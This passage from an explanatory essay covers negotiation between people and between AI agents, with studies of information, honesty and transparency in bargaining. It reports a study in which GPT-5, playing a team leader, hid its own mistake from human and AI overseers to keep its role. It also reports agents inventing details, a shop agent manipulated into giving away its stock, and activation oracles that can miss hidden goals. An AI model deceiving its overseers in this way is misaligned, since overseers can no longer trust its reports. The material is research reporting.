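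In the raw data, bargains with messages succeeded less often than those without. This comparison is misleading, because people are more likely to write when the item is expensive, and probably also when their offer is aggressive, and such bargains tend to fail anyway.

Backus and colleagues instead used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. After 23 May, the success rate rose by 0.46 percentage points among desktop buyers and by 0.06 points among mobile buyers. Anything else that changed on eBay that month should have affected both groups, so the 0.40-point difference is the estimated effect of making messages available. Adjusting for price, product category, holidays and weather raises the estimate to 0.42. The method assumes that the two groups' success rates would otherwise have changed by the same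 amount, and the researchers found no sign that the rates were diverging in the six weeks before the change.

The effect looks tiny because only about 6% of desktop bargains included a message. If the whole effect came from those bargains, messages raised their chance of success by 7.7 percentage points. Since 56% of all bargains failed, this is a 14% reduction in failures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 12 points.

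Some of the failed bargains could not have produced a deal that benefited both sides, so messages may have prevented a larger share of the failures where such a deal was possible than of failures overall. Backus and colleagues add that some buyers and sellers may have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, which would appear in their data as a failure.

People began using messages within days, but the effect on sales took about four weeks to build up. Sellers seem to have spent that time learning what to write. Those who sent many messages wrote increasingly similar ones, while buyers, most of whom wrote only once, showed no such trend. Experienced sellers typically wrote polite, precise messages that emphasised costs, especially eBay's commission of around 10% of the sale price. Less experienced sellers were more effusive and tended to praise the product.

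A seller's mention of the commission is more than cheap talk, because the buyer can look the commission up. He learns that an offer of 50 euros would leave her with about 45. This gives him a reason to raise his estimate of her limit, though it doesn't reveal the limit.

Messages that resembled those of the tenth week were more likely to be followed by a sale. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Backus and colleagues compared messages from the same seller, so it may partly reflect differences between sellers.

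Backus and colleagues suggest that messages might make bargainers more generous or change what they believe about each other. They cannot separate these explanations with their data, so the study doesn't show that messages helped people read each other. The result is also compatible with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. If haggling on eBay falls as far short of the best possible procedure as it does among car dealers, messages could lead to more deals without anyone being more honest than is in their own interest.

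### A market run by AI agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent, and each participant had a budget of $100. For a week, the agents bargained in ordinary language on the messaging service Slack, without consulting the people they represented.

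The agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods. These deals were made in the real market, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic ran three other markets in parallel for comparison. One also used only Opus. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until the end.

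The table shows the estimated advantage of having an Opus agent. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
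| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

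A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus had asked for $60 and attracted several bidders, while Haiku had asked for $40 and then come down. Much of the difference came from the opening prices, which were set before either agent had a buyer to read, so the price gap doesn't show that Opus was better at reading its counterparties.

Participants with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. With so few people, a modest preference for Opus could easily go undetected. But participants could see the results of all four markets when they answered, so they had more to compare than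 a customer of such an agent normally would.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. If this holds more widely, a counterparty might learn more from knowing which model an agent runs on than from knowing that its principal told it to bargain aggressively. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's instructions to their agents had effects.

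#### What the agents could see

Each agent could read the offers and replies that others addressed to it, and the published exchanges show agents greeting each other by their principals' names. In the Opus-only markets, all agents shared the same weights, but this did not reveal an agent's price limits because those were in its own instructions. Anthropic doesn't report whether agents knew which model a counterparty ran on.

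Some agents revealed how much they could spend. One participant had asked his agent to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. When it advertised for a bicycle, it said it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket", then pleaded poverty when a seller asked for about $75. Another agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said in the same message that its principal had allowed it to buy one thing for under $5, so the seller knew there was room to ask for more. Two published exchanges can't show how common this was, but keeping a limit in private instructions clearly doesn't make an agent opaque if the agent mentions the limit.

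Agents could also mislead each other without any strategic purpose. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic thinks the agent invented such details because it was playing the part of a person online. A counterparty that believed the story would have been misled about the principal.

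These agents worked for colleagues, one of whom asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want to seem like a haggler. Strangers have more reason to exploit an agent's weaknesses. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The episode shows how easily people can manipulate such an agent, but not whether another agent could.

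### Why payments reveal little about bargaining

There is very little public data on bargains between AI agents. More is available on bargains between people. eBay let Backus and colleagues release the offers from its American site, and researchers can also use Larsen's records of car negotiations. Anthropic's four markets for AI agents produced 782 sales in total, and only 186 were real. In other experiments, such as those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents haggle over real product listings, but only in simulation.

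Companies already use AI agents to negotiate contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent that haggles for sellers on Xianyu, an online flea market. But the use of these agents doesn't show what terms they get or what deals they miss. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, expect delegated transactions to be harder to audit, and say that companies still have to define what fairness means when machines negotiate.

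Larsen had to infer the dealers' limits from their behavior, but an AI agent's limit is often written in its instructions. A researcher with both sides' instructions and every offer could count the missed deals directly, provided the principals had told their agents their true limits.

The total value of agents' payments can't substitute for such records, because an agent can pay without negotiating, as when it reorders printer paper at the listed price. Best Offer accounted for about 10% of eBay's $84 billion in trade in 2016, so most of the money was spent without this kind of bargaining. Payment records also omit every negotiation that ended without a deal.

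## Experiments with language-model negotiators

Researchers who run both agents in a negotiation can show one agent the other's limit and run the same bargain again. This helps them tell whether an agent does badly because its counterparty is opaque or because it fails to use what it can see.

### Losses that hidden information does not explain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on supply contracts. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely.

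The experiment varied the buyer's demand (high or low), which side made the first offer, and how much each side lost by waiting (four combinations). The instructions gave this loss as a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after each extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth 100 now is worth 90 a round later. Each model played a copy of itself 15 times in each of the 16 conditions, for a total of 2,160 negotiations across all models.

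Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which ideal bargainers face the same hidden demand. If the buyer moves first, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. Deals take 1.25 rounds on average, and hidden demand reduces the pair's possible gains by only 3.6% after accounting for delay.

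The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average and kept only 66.2% of the gains after discounting for delay. About 30 of the 34 percentage points they lost came from how they bargained rather than from the hidden demand. The discount factors are artificial, though, since a round between two programs takes seconds. Without discounting, the models kept 95.4% of the gains, and ideal bargainers would have kept almost all of them. Most of the models' remaining loss came from poorly chosen contract terms, and about a quarter came from failed deals.

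In some models' negotiations, one party accepted a contract that lost it money, although the instructions told both parties to refuse such contracts. This happened in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations but never with the three strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Newer models have since surpassed all nine models tested.

The buyer's demand stayed private in every version of this experiment, so the results cannot show what the agents would have done if the seller had known it.

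### How true information can lose a deal

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied only what the agents knew. They tested ten models, including recent ones like GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, copies of one model played against each other, and each tried to maximise its own gains.

In one game, two agents bartered goods. In another, three buyers and three sellers took part in an auction. The table compares agents that knew everyone's exact values with agents that knew only rankings (which good the other agent preferred, or which traders had the highest values and lowest costs).

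| Game | Model | Gains with rankings only | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

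Exact information about the other side's values can reduce the total gains from barter. Suppose A has two apples, which it values at 2 each, and B has two pears, which it also values at 2 each. Each values the other's fruit at 6. If they swap everything, each gains 8. If A knows only that B prefers apples, it has little reason to expect better terms than two for two. But if A knows B's exact values, it can tell that B would still gain from giving both pears for one apple. A then gains 10 and B gains 2. The total falls from 16 to 12 because one apple stays with A, which values it less than B does.

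These made-up values reproduce the pattern in two conversations between Claude Sonnet 5 agents that Erdogan and colleagues published. With only rankings, the agents swapped two units for two and got the maximum total gain, but with exact values they swapped one for two and got 75% of it. On average, though, Sonnet 5 was among the models that did better with exact values. When traders use money, a tougher bargainer can ask for a higher price, but in barter it has to hand over fewer goods, which can leave some goods with the party that values them less.

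Several models made more counter-offers that raised their own gain and lowered the total when they knew exact values than when they knew only rankings. In markets that gave the second agent the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol's agents averaged 1.50 of these counter-offers per negotiation with exact values and 0.63 with rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counter-offers, but its total gains rose because it had missed many good trades when it knew only rankings and so had more room to improve.

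In the auction, each trader names one price at the same time as the others and cannot revise it. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the ask. With exact values, sellers of every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The rules still matched the right traders, but their bids were now lower than the asks, so they didn't trade.

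The same thing could happen in the bicycle sale if each side knew the other's limit and they had to write down prices without talking. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay 100 might ask for 90, while a buyer who knows that the seller would accept 60 might offer 70, and the sale would fail even though both know the limits. Any price from 60 to 100 would be an equilibrium if both wrote it down, so even ideal players could fail to choose the same one. As this explanation would lead us to expect, exact values did the most harm where there was the most to divide. They reduced completed trades for nine of the ten models in markets with wide margins, while several models completed more trades in markets with narrow margins.

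When a buyer and a seller took turns making offers, exact information made deals more likely. Grok 4.7's agents, which could exchange up to six messages, agreed in 80% of bargains when they knew only whether a worthwhile price existed and in 100% when they knew both sides' price limits. But the agents then split the gains very unevenly. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal from 0 to 1 by how evenly it divides the gains, and Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly the score of a 96–4 split.

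Whoever made the only offer took almost all the gains, as theory predicts. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both sides' limits and could exchange only two messages, an offer and a reply, the seller got 97.3% of the gains if it made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. Longer conversations made the split more even for most models, though much less so for Grok 4.7.

Exact information also helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods to barter instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Talk could replace some of this information. Allowing GPT-5.1's agents twelve messages instead of two raised their gains by 30.6 percentage points when each knew only its own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. A mediator that knew the exact values and proposed trades for both agents to accept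 came close to the maximum. So exact information does harm mainly when it is given to agents that will use it against each other.

Erdogan and colleagues chose some of the markets because those markets rewarded tough bargaining. The study's margins of error do not account for variation in a model's replies from one run to the next. The largest falls, of about 30 percentage points, are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points might be.

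### When only one agent knows the other's limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite of the theoretical prediction that a bargainer will profit from knowing its counterparty's limit. Copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the average of the two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Five models each played 80 bargains in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither knew the other's.

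Agents agreed in at least 97.5% of bargains in every condition, so hiding their limits prevented almost no deals. But this was an easy test, because the seller's cost was always below a certain price and the buyer's value was always above it. An agent that knew the other side's range could be sure that this price suited both of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to such cases, since it requires the two ranges to overlap.

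The effect on the division of the gains was much larger. When both agents knew both limits, sellers got 43–50% of the gains, depending on the model. When only the seller knew both limits, the seller got just 28–42%, and when only the buyer knew them, the buyer got 32–37%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that informed agents made concessions towards the ambitious prices their uninformed counterparties named. An agent that knows both limits can work out an even split and may treat it as a reasonable target, while an agent that knows only its own limit starts from a price that suits it. The rules also prevented the informed agent from making a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is how the informed party captures the gains in the simplest theory. Erdogan and colleagues similarly found that an informed agent that moved second could end up with less than its uninformed counterparty.

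The information probably still had some value, because training made agents better at exploiting it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer. When the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller did not know the buyer's, training raised the buyer's share of the gains by 34–37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the share rose by only 10–14 points. Part of this difference may arise because the buyer trained only in the first condition.

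The trained agents also became less honest. After one training method, sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money. These buyers knew their limits and accepted anyway. The five untrained models in the main experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and stronger models have since appeared. If newer negotiators have had more training of this kind, being readable could hurt an agent more than these results suggest.

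### How well models read a counterparty

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how well models read a counterparty. Thirteen models bargained over a price with a fixed program whose limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. A language model put the program's moves into words but could not change them. Each of the thirteen models played 1,800 negotiations and reported its beliefs about the counterparty in each round.

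All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 90% of the possible deals and took between 52% and 69% of the gains. GPT-4o-mini took 19%, and a simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer took 39%.

To find out why the models fell short, Zhang and colleagues calculated a nearly ideal strategy for this counterparty. They then gave the models the best estimate of the hidden facts that anyone could make from the offers and messages so far, and after that the hidden facts themselves. The table shows how much of the gap to the ideal each kind of help closed.

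| Model | Closed by the best estimate | Closed by then revealing the truth | Still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini did badly even when it knew the counterparty's limit, so its problem was incompetence. Opus 4.7 did very well when it knew the limit, and even beat the reference strategy, which was only an approximation, so its main obstacle was opacity. The small effect of the best estimate is harder to interpret. The conversation may have contained too little evidence about the hidden facts, or the models may have been bad at acting on probabilities.

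Opus 4.7 made good use of the truth about its counterparty's limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but informed copies of it got the smaller share in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargains. Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparty always moved its offers towards its own limit, so a model that knew the limit could profit by waiting. A copy of Opus 4.7 would not concede so predictably. Zhang and colleagues also let models reason at length before each move, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues turned that setting off for the Claude models. The benefit of knowing a limit evidently depends on how the counterparty concedes, and perhaps on how long the agent can reason.

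For every leading model, the error in its reported beliefs about the counterparty stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, although this may partly be because easy negotiations ended early. Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee good results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but only average gains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than three times as much as GPT-4o-mini despite having the least accurate beliefs.

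All thirteen models took a smaller share, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, when the counterparty's tone reflected its true stance than when it revealed little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly counterparty and reacting badly to pressure. The effect shrank for all eleven models that they retested with real product prices from Amazon, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents a firmer reference point. All thirteen models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them.

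#### Leaks and bluffs

Agents can reveal private information through their offers. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, buyers that moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so a seller could tell high demand from low almost at once. Ideal buyers that move first also reveal their demand, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a high-demand buyer can sometimes do better by posing as a low-demand one, and a classifier applied to the models' reasoning found this tactic in only about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns. The tactic was rarest when the buyer was impatient, which is when the theory predicts it should be most common.

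Sellers appear to have made little use of these leaks. Negotiations took 2.97 rounds on average when the buyer moved first and revealed its demand, and 2.99 when the seller moved first. Ideal bargainers would have taken 1 and 1.5 rounds, respectively. Revealing the buyer's demand did not lead to a quick deal, though the agents may have spent the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

Agents protected their limits better in what they wrote. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade how honestly agents described their own limits, on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding the truth without lying, and 4 is fully helpful. Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. By comparison, 56% of the Nottingham students with something to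 hide told the truth when they met face to face.

Their counterparties, which knew only their own limits, were somewhat gullible. They scored between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents scored below 2. The gullible agents still did better on price, so the informed side gained little from its misleading claims.

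Some agents caught bluffs. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' barter games, a GPT-5.1 agent described a counter-offer as more balanced when it would have raised its share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even trade. In another game, a Gemini agent rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no worthwhile trade existed and secured the best one possible. These agents could check the claims against numbers they had, which makes a bluff easier to catch than a false statement about a private limit.

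### Copies of one model and mixtures of models

An agent might read a copy of itself more easily than a different model, because the copy would respond as the agent itself would. One indirect test is to compare the results of negotiations between copies with those between different models. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with each other in 1,440 further negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. The table shows each model's share of the gains.

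| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the others | As seller, against a copy | As seller, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

A model's results against copies of itself were a poor guide to its results against other models. Qwen3-Max does very well as a buyer against itself, mostly because it is a weak seller.

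Pairs of copies did slightly better than pairs of different models. Ignoring the cost of delay, the three models realised on average 98.9% of the possible gains against copies and about 96.8% against each other. Almost all of the difference comes from negotiations in which Qwen3-Max sold to another model, which realised 92–94%, while the other mixed pairings stayed above 98%. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, efficiency was no lower than when each played itself. These results are weak evidence that copies have an advantage, and they can't show whether copies read each other better or just share habits.

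Erdogan and colleagues also mixed four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. All six combinations did worse in auctions with exact values than with rankings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Exact information therefore does harm even when the two sides are different models.

Knowing which model a counterparty runs on could still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept a recognisable bargaining style against every version of the simulated counterparty. For example, some opened with an ambitious price and held it, while others conceded quickly. A buyer who knew it was facing Qwen3-Max could have held out for a better price.

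But an agent's instructions can affect the outcome more than its model does. In the mixed matches, the buyer's share was 81% when the instructions made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and 46% when they did the reverse. Swapping the two models' roles changed it by only 7 to 18 percentage points. As further evidence that instructions strongly affect results, Liang and Xu cite a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that conducted 182,812 negotiations.

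### Agents that can see each other's code or instructions

For a long time, programs could make use of a counterparty's code only in principle. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The programs were so bad at analysing the code that the top three ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names, and 84% when they replaced every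 name with a random string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Current models are far stronger than o4-mini and may well do better.

Gauthier's condition gives a rough idea of whether 88% accuracy would be enough for conditional cooperation to do better than defection. Suppose agents correctly identified conditional cooperators 88% of the time, and defectors equally often. Two conditional cooperators would recognise each other in about 77% of meetings, and a defector would fool a conditional cooperator in 12%, a ratio of about 6.5. With the payoffs used earlier, the required ratio is 5 if a quarter of the population cooperates conditionally and 11 if only a tenth does, so 88% accuracy would be enough in the first case but not the second. In Frank's experiment, people who talked for half an hour achieved a ratio of only about 1.3.

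This comparison makes the models look better than it should, because their test involved one very simple opponent. They never had to predict a program that was also predicting them. The programs' writers also had no reason to disguise what the code did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs that played against each other in ten-round matches. The agents were based on Kimi K2, a model that others have since surpassed. The programs could read each other's code during the match, and the agents could read their opponent's last program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

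The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, but the agents kept responding to each other. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, most agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Such a program needs to see only its opponent's moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful the opponent's code would be in a single encounter.

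Access to the code did not guarantee cooperation. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote programs mainly to mislead, and they did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive agents could prevail in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

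An agent may also see part of its counterparty's instructions. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested this with older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which played the prisoner's dilemma with or without knowing their opponent's assigned personality. With one pair of personalities, agents that knew their opponent's personality got very similar scores from game to game in English, but their scores varied more in French. The information was the same in both languages, so the difference came from how the models handled it.

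Glass tested whether models can interpret complete strategies written in plain English. One player has 60 and either splits it equally with a second player or keeps it all, depending on the second player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 only interpreted the strategies, reading both and deciding what the first player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so receiving a share adds about five times as much to a player's score as giving one subtracts.

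The most successful strategy shared with those who would share with it, and scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that never shared scored 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 interpreted the same 81 pairings and agreed with Opus 4.6 on 97.5% and 96.3% of them, respectively. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too lenient towards exploiters.

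In this game, a player who is misread as uncooperative loses about five times as much as a player who shares by mistake, so players have an incentive to write strategies that others can easily understand. The principals of agents that face proof-based programs have the same incentive.

When two strategies each share only if the other would, their texts are consistent with both sharing or both refusing. Proof-based programs need Löb's theorem to determine which happens. In Glass's experiment, the model interpreting the strategies resolved the case in favor of sharing, which Glass attributes to the interpreter's tendencies and not to the strategies themselves. Players relying on such a strategy would therefore need to know how the model reading it handles this case. The interpreter also had no stake in the result, and no player could depart from its published text. In contrast, a negotiating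 agent that reads its counterparty's instructions has a stake in how it interprets them and must trust the counterparty to follow them.

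## Arguments that advanced AIs would be more opaque, or less, than people

The strategies in Glass's experiment were easy for a model to interpret because they were all short, public and in plain English. An advanced AI might store its goals across billions of learned numbers and act on secret instructions. In the talk *Open-source learning*, Clifton nevertheless assumed that AI systems are more transparent to each other than people are, and DiGiovanni and Clifton later suggested that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their workings legible. Leskelä gives arguments for both sides and expects some pairs of AIs to read each other much more easily than other pairs can.

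### How much AIs have in common

People are so alike that they can predict a stranger partly by imagining themselves in the stranger's place. A seller who has never met the buyer still knows that the buyer gets tired, resents being cheated and would rather not haggle all day.

AIs could be much less alike than people, because developers can give them different designs, training data and goals, including goals no person has ever had. An agent that imagined itself in the place of such a counterparty could be confidently wrong. Leskelä, crediting Richard Ngo, adds that people may also be readable because evolution adapted them for social life.

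An agent can learn from data to predict a counterparty it doesn't resemble, just as it could learn to predict the weather. An AI with a million records of another model's negotiations might predict that model better than most people predict a colleague. Many agents also run on the same few base models, and two agents that share a model are more alike than identical twins, at least until their principals give them different instructions.

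Neither reply applies to every pair of agents. A new or custom-built agent has no long trail of records and may share little with its counterparty. Pairs of AIs therefore probably vary more in similarity than pairs of people do, from exact copies to agents with almost nothing in common.

Leskelä suggests that agents with little in common could use intermediaries. Suppose A can read B because they share many internal parts, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C could then verify an agreement through B. She thinks trust may pass along such chains fairly well, but errors accumulate. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that every link is right is 81% for a chain of two and 59% for a chain of five.

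### Bodies, names and tone of voice

A person has one body, which makes it hard to stay anonymous or hide from the police. A program could break an agreement, copy itself to another machine and bargain again under a new name. Its counterparties would have less history to judge it by, and less reason to think that fear of punishment would keep it honest.

This argument works best for small agents that anyone can run. The most capable systems need data centres, whose owners and addresses a court can find. Companies don't have bodies either, but they can bargain because their names, accounts and contracts persist. An AI that acts for a known company could rely on the same arrangements.

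AIs also lack the involuntary signs that Frank's theory of emotions depends on. An agent's principal can choose its tone, as one participant in Anthropic's market did when he asked his agent to talk like a cowboy. The lack of involuntary signs matters little for catching lies, since people do that barely better than chance, but it matters more if meeting in person makes people honest, as some of the bargaining experiments suggest.

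*Do models lie more to other models*, an informal study posted online, offers a little evidence about how honest models are with each other. GPT-5 played an AI team leader at a fictional firm. It had wrongly cleared a warning flag, and it knew that admitting this might end its role. The overseer, whether human or AI, would take its report at face value, so the chance of being caught was the same in both cases. GPT-5 deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%.

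The model might simply write more impersonally to an AI, in a way that looks like deception. To test this, the study kept the AI overseer and added a director who asked for the review but took no part in it. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI, and in 29 of 50 when the director was human. The model seems to have responded to whether a person had asked for the review, even one who would never read the report.

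These rates determine how much an overseer can learn from a denial. Suppose half of all agents in this position are at fault, and innocent agents always deny it. After hearing a denial, a human overseer should lower the probability of fault from 50% to 36%, but an AI overseer should lower it only to 48%.

The study used one model, which others have since surpassed, and two similar scenarios without bargaining. Still, it suggests that an AI's honesty towards people may not carry over to other AIs. Cheap talk between agents could then be even less informative than cheap talk between people, although most bargains have a human principal on the other side whom an agent could mention.

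### Minds that nobody designed

Leskelä explains that early writers on AI safety expected so much transparency because they often assumed that advanced AI would come from a theory of intelligence. Its design would then be elegant, and its goals might fit in a compact formula that another AI could read.

Today's systems are trained instead, and no line of their code specifies a goal, which is why the comparison with MRI scans is made. Greater intelligence may help less than expected in understanding them. Leskelä points out that the nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and that researchers who know how they connect still mostly can't explain the worm's behavior.

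Software is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can return a model to an earlier state, change one connection and run it again as often as they like, which biologists can't do with a living worm. Another AI that had the model's weights could run the same experiments.

Advanced AIs might also redesign themselves, or build successors, to be easier to read. In that case, Leskelä writes, early systems would be bad at making credible commitments despite being more capable than people in other ways, and their successors would be good at it. One reason for hope is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that many different models can often do the same task equally well, so some of them are probably understandable. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially when competitors care about computing costs.

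She is also not convinced that a mind made of separate modules would be much easier to check. An agent could use a trustworthy module as part of an untrustworthy plan, and human brains are probably quite modular without being transparent.

Redesign has another weakness, even if the new design is perfectly readable. An agent could start something in the outside world that endangers the counterparty, and then rebuild itself. The danger would remain even though inspectors would find an honest agent with no bad intentions.

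### What researchers can read inside a model

Blushing can reveal what a person is trying to hide, and a model's activations might do the same for an AI. Activations are the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Some training questions were about the instructions the other model had received. They then tested these models on tasks that were not in the training, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it, or detecting how extra training had changed a model's behavior.

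That is close to what a bargainer would want, but anyone who can record an agent's activations while it bargains has access to the machine it runs on. They could probably read the price limit in its instructions. An oracle would be more useful for finding things the instructions leave out, such as a goal the agent acquired in training or a plan to break the deal later.

The oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some additional training, so a bargainer can't build its own oracle of this kind without the counterparty's weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. If the counterparty supplies the oracle, it could choose one that misses whatever it wants to hide.

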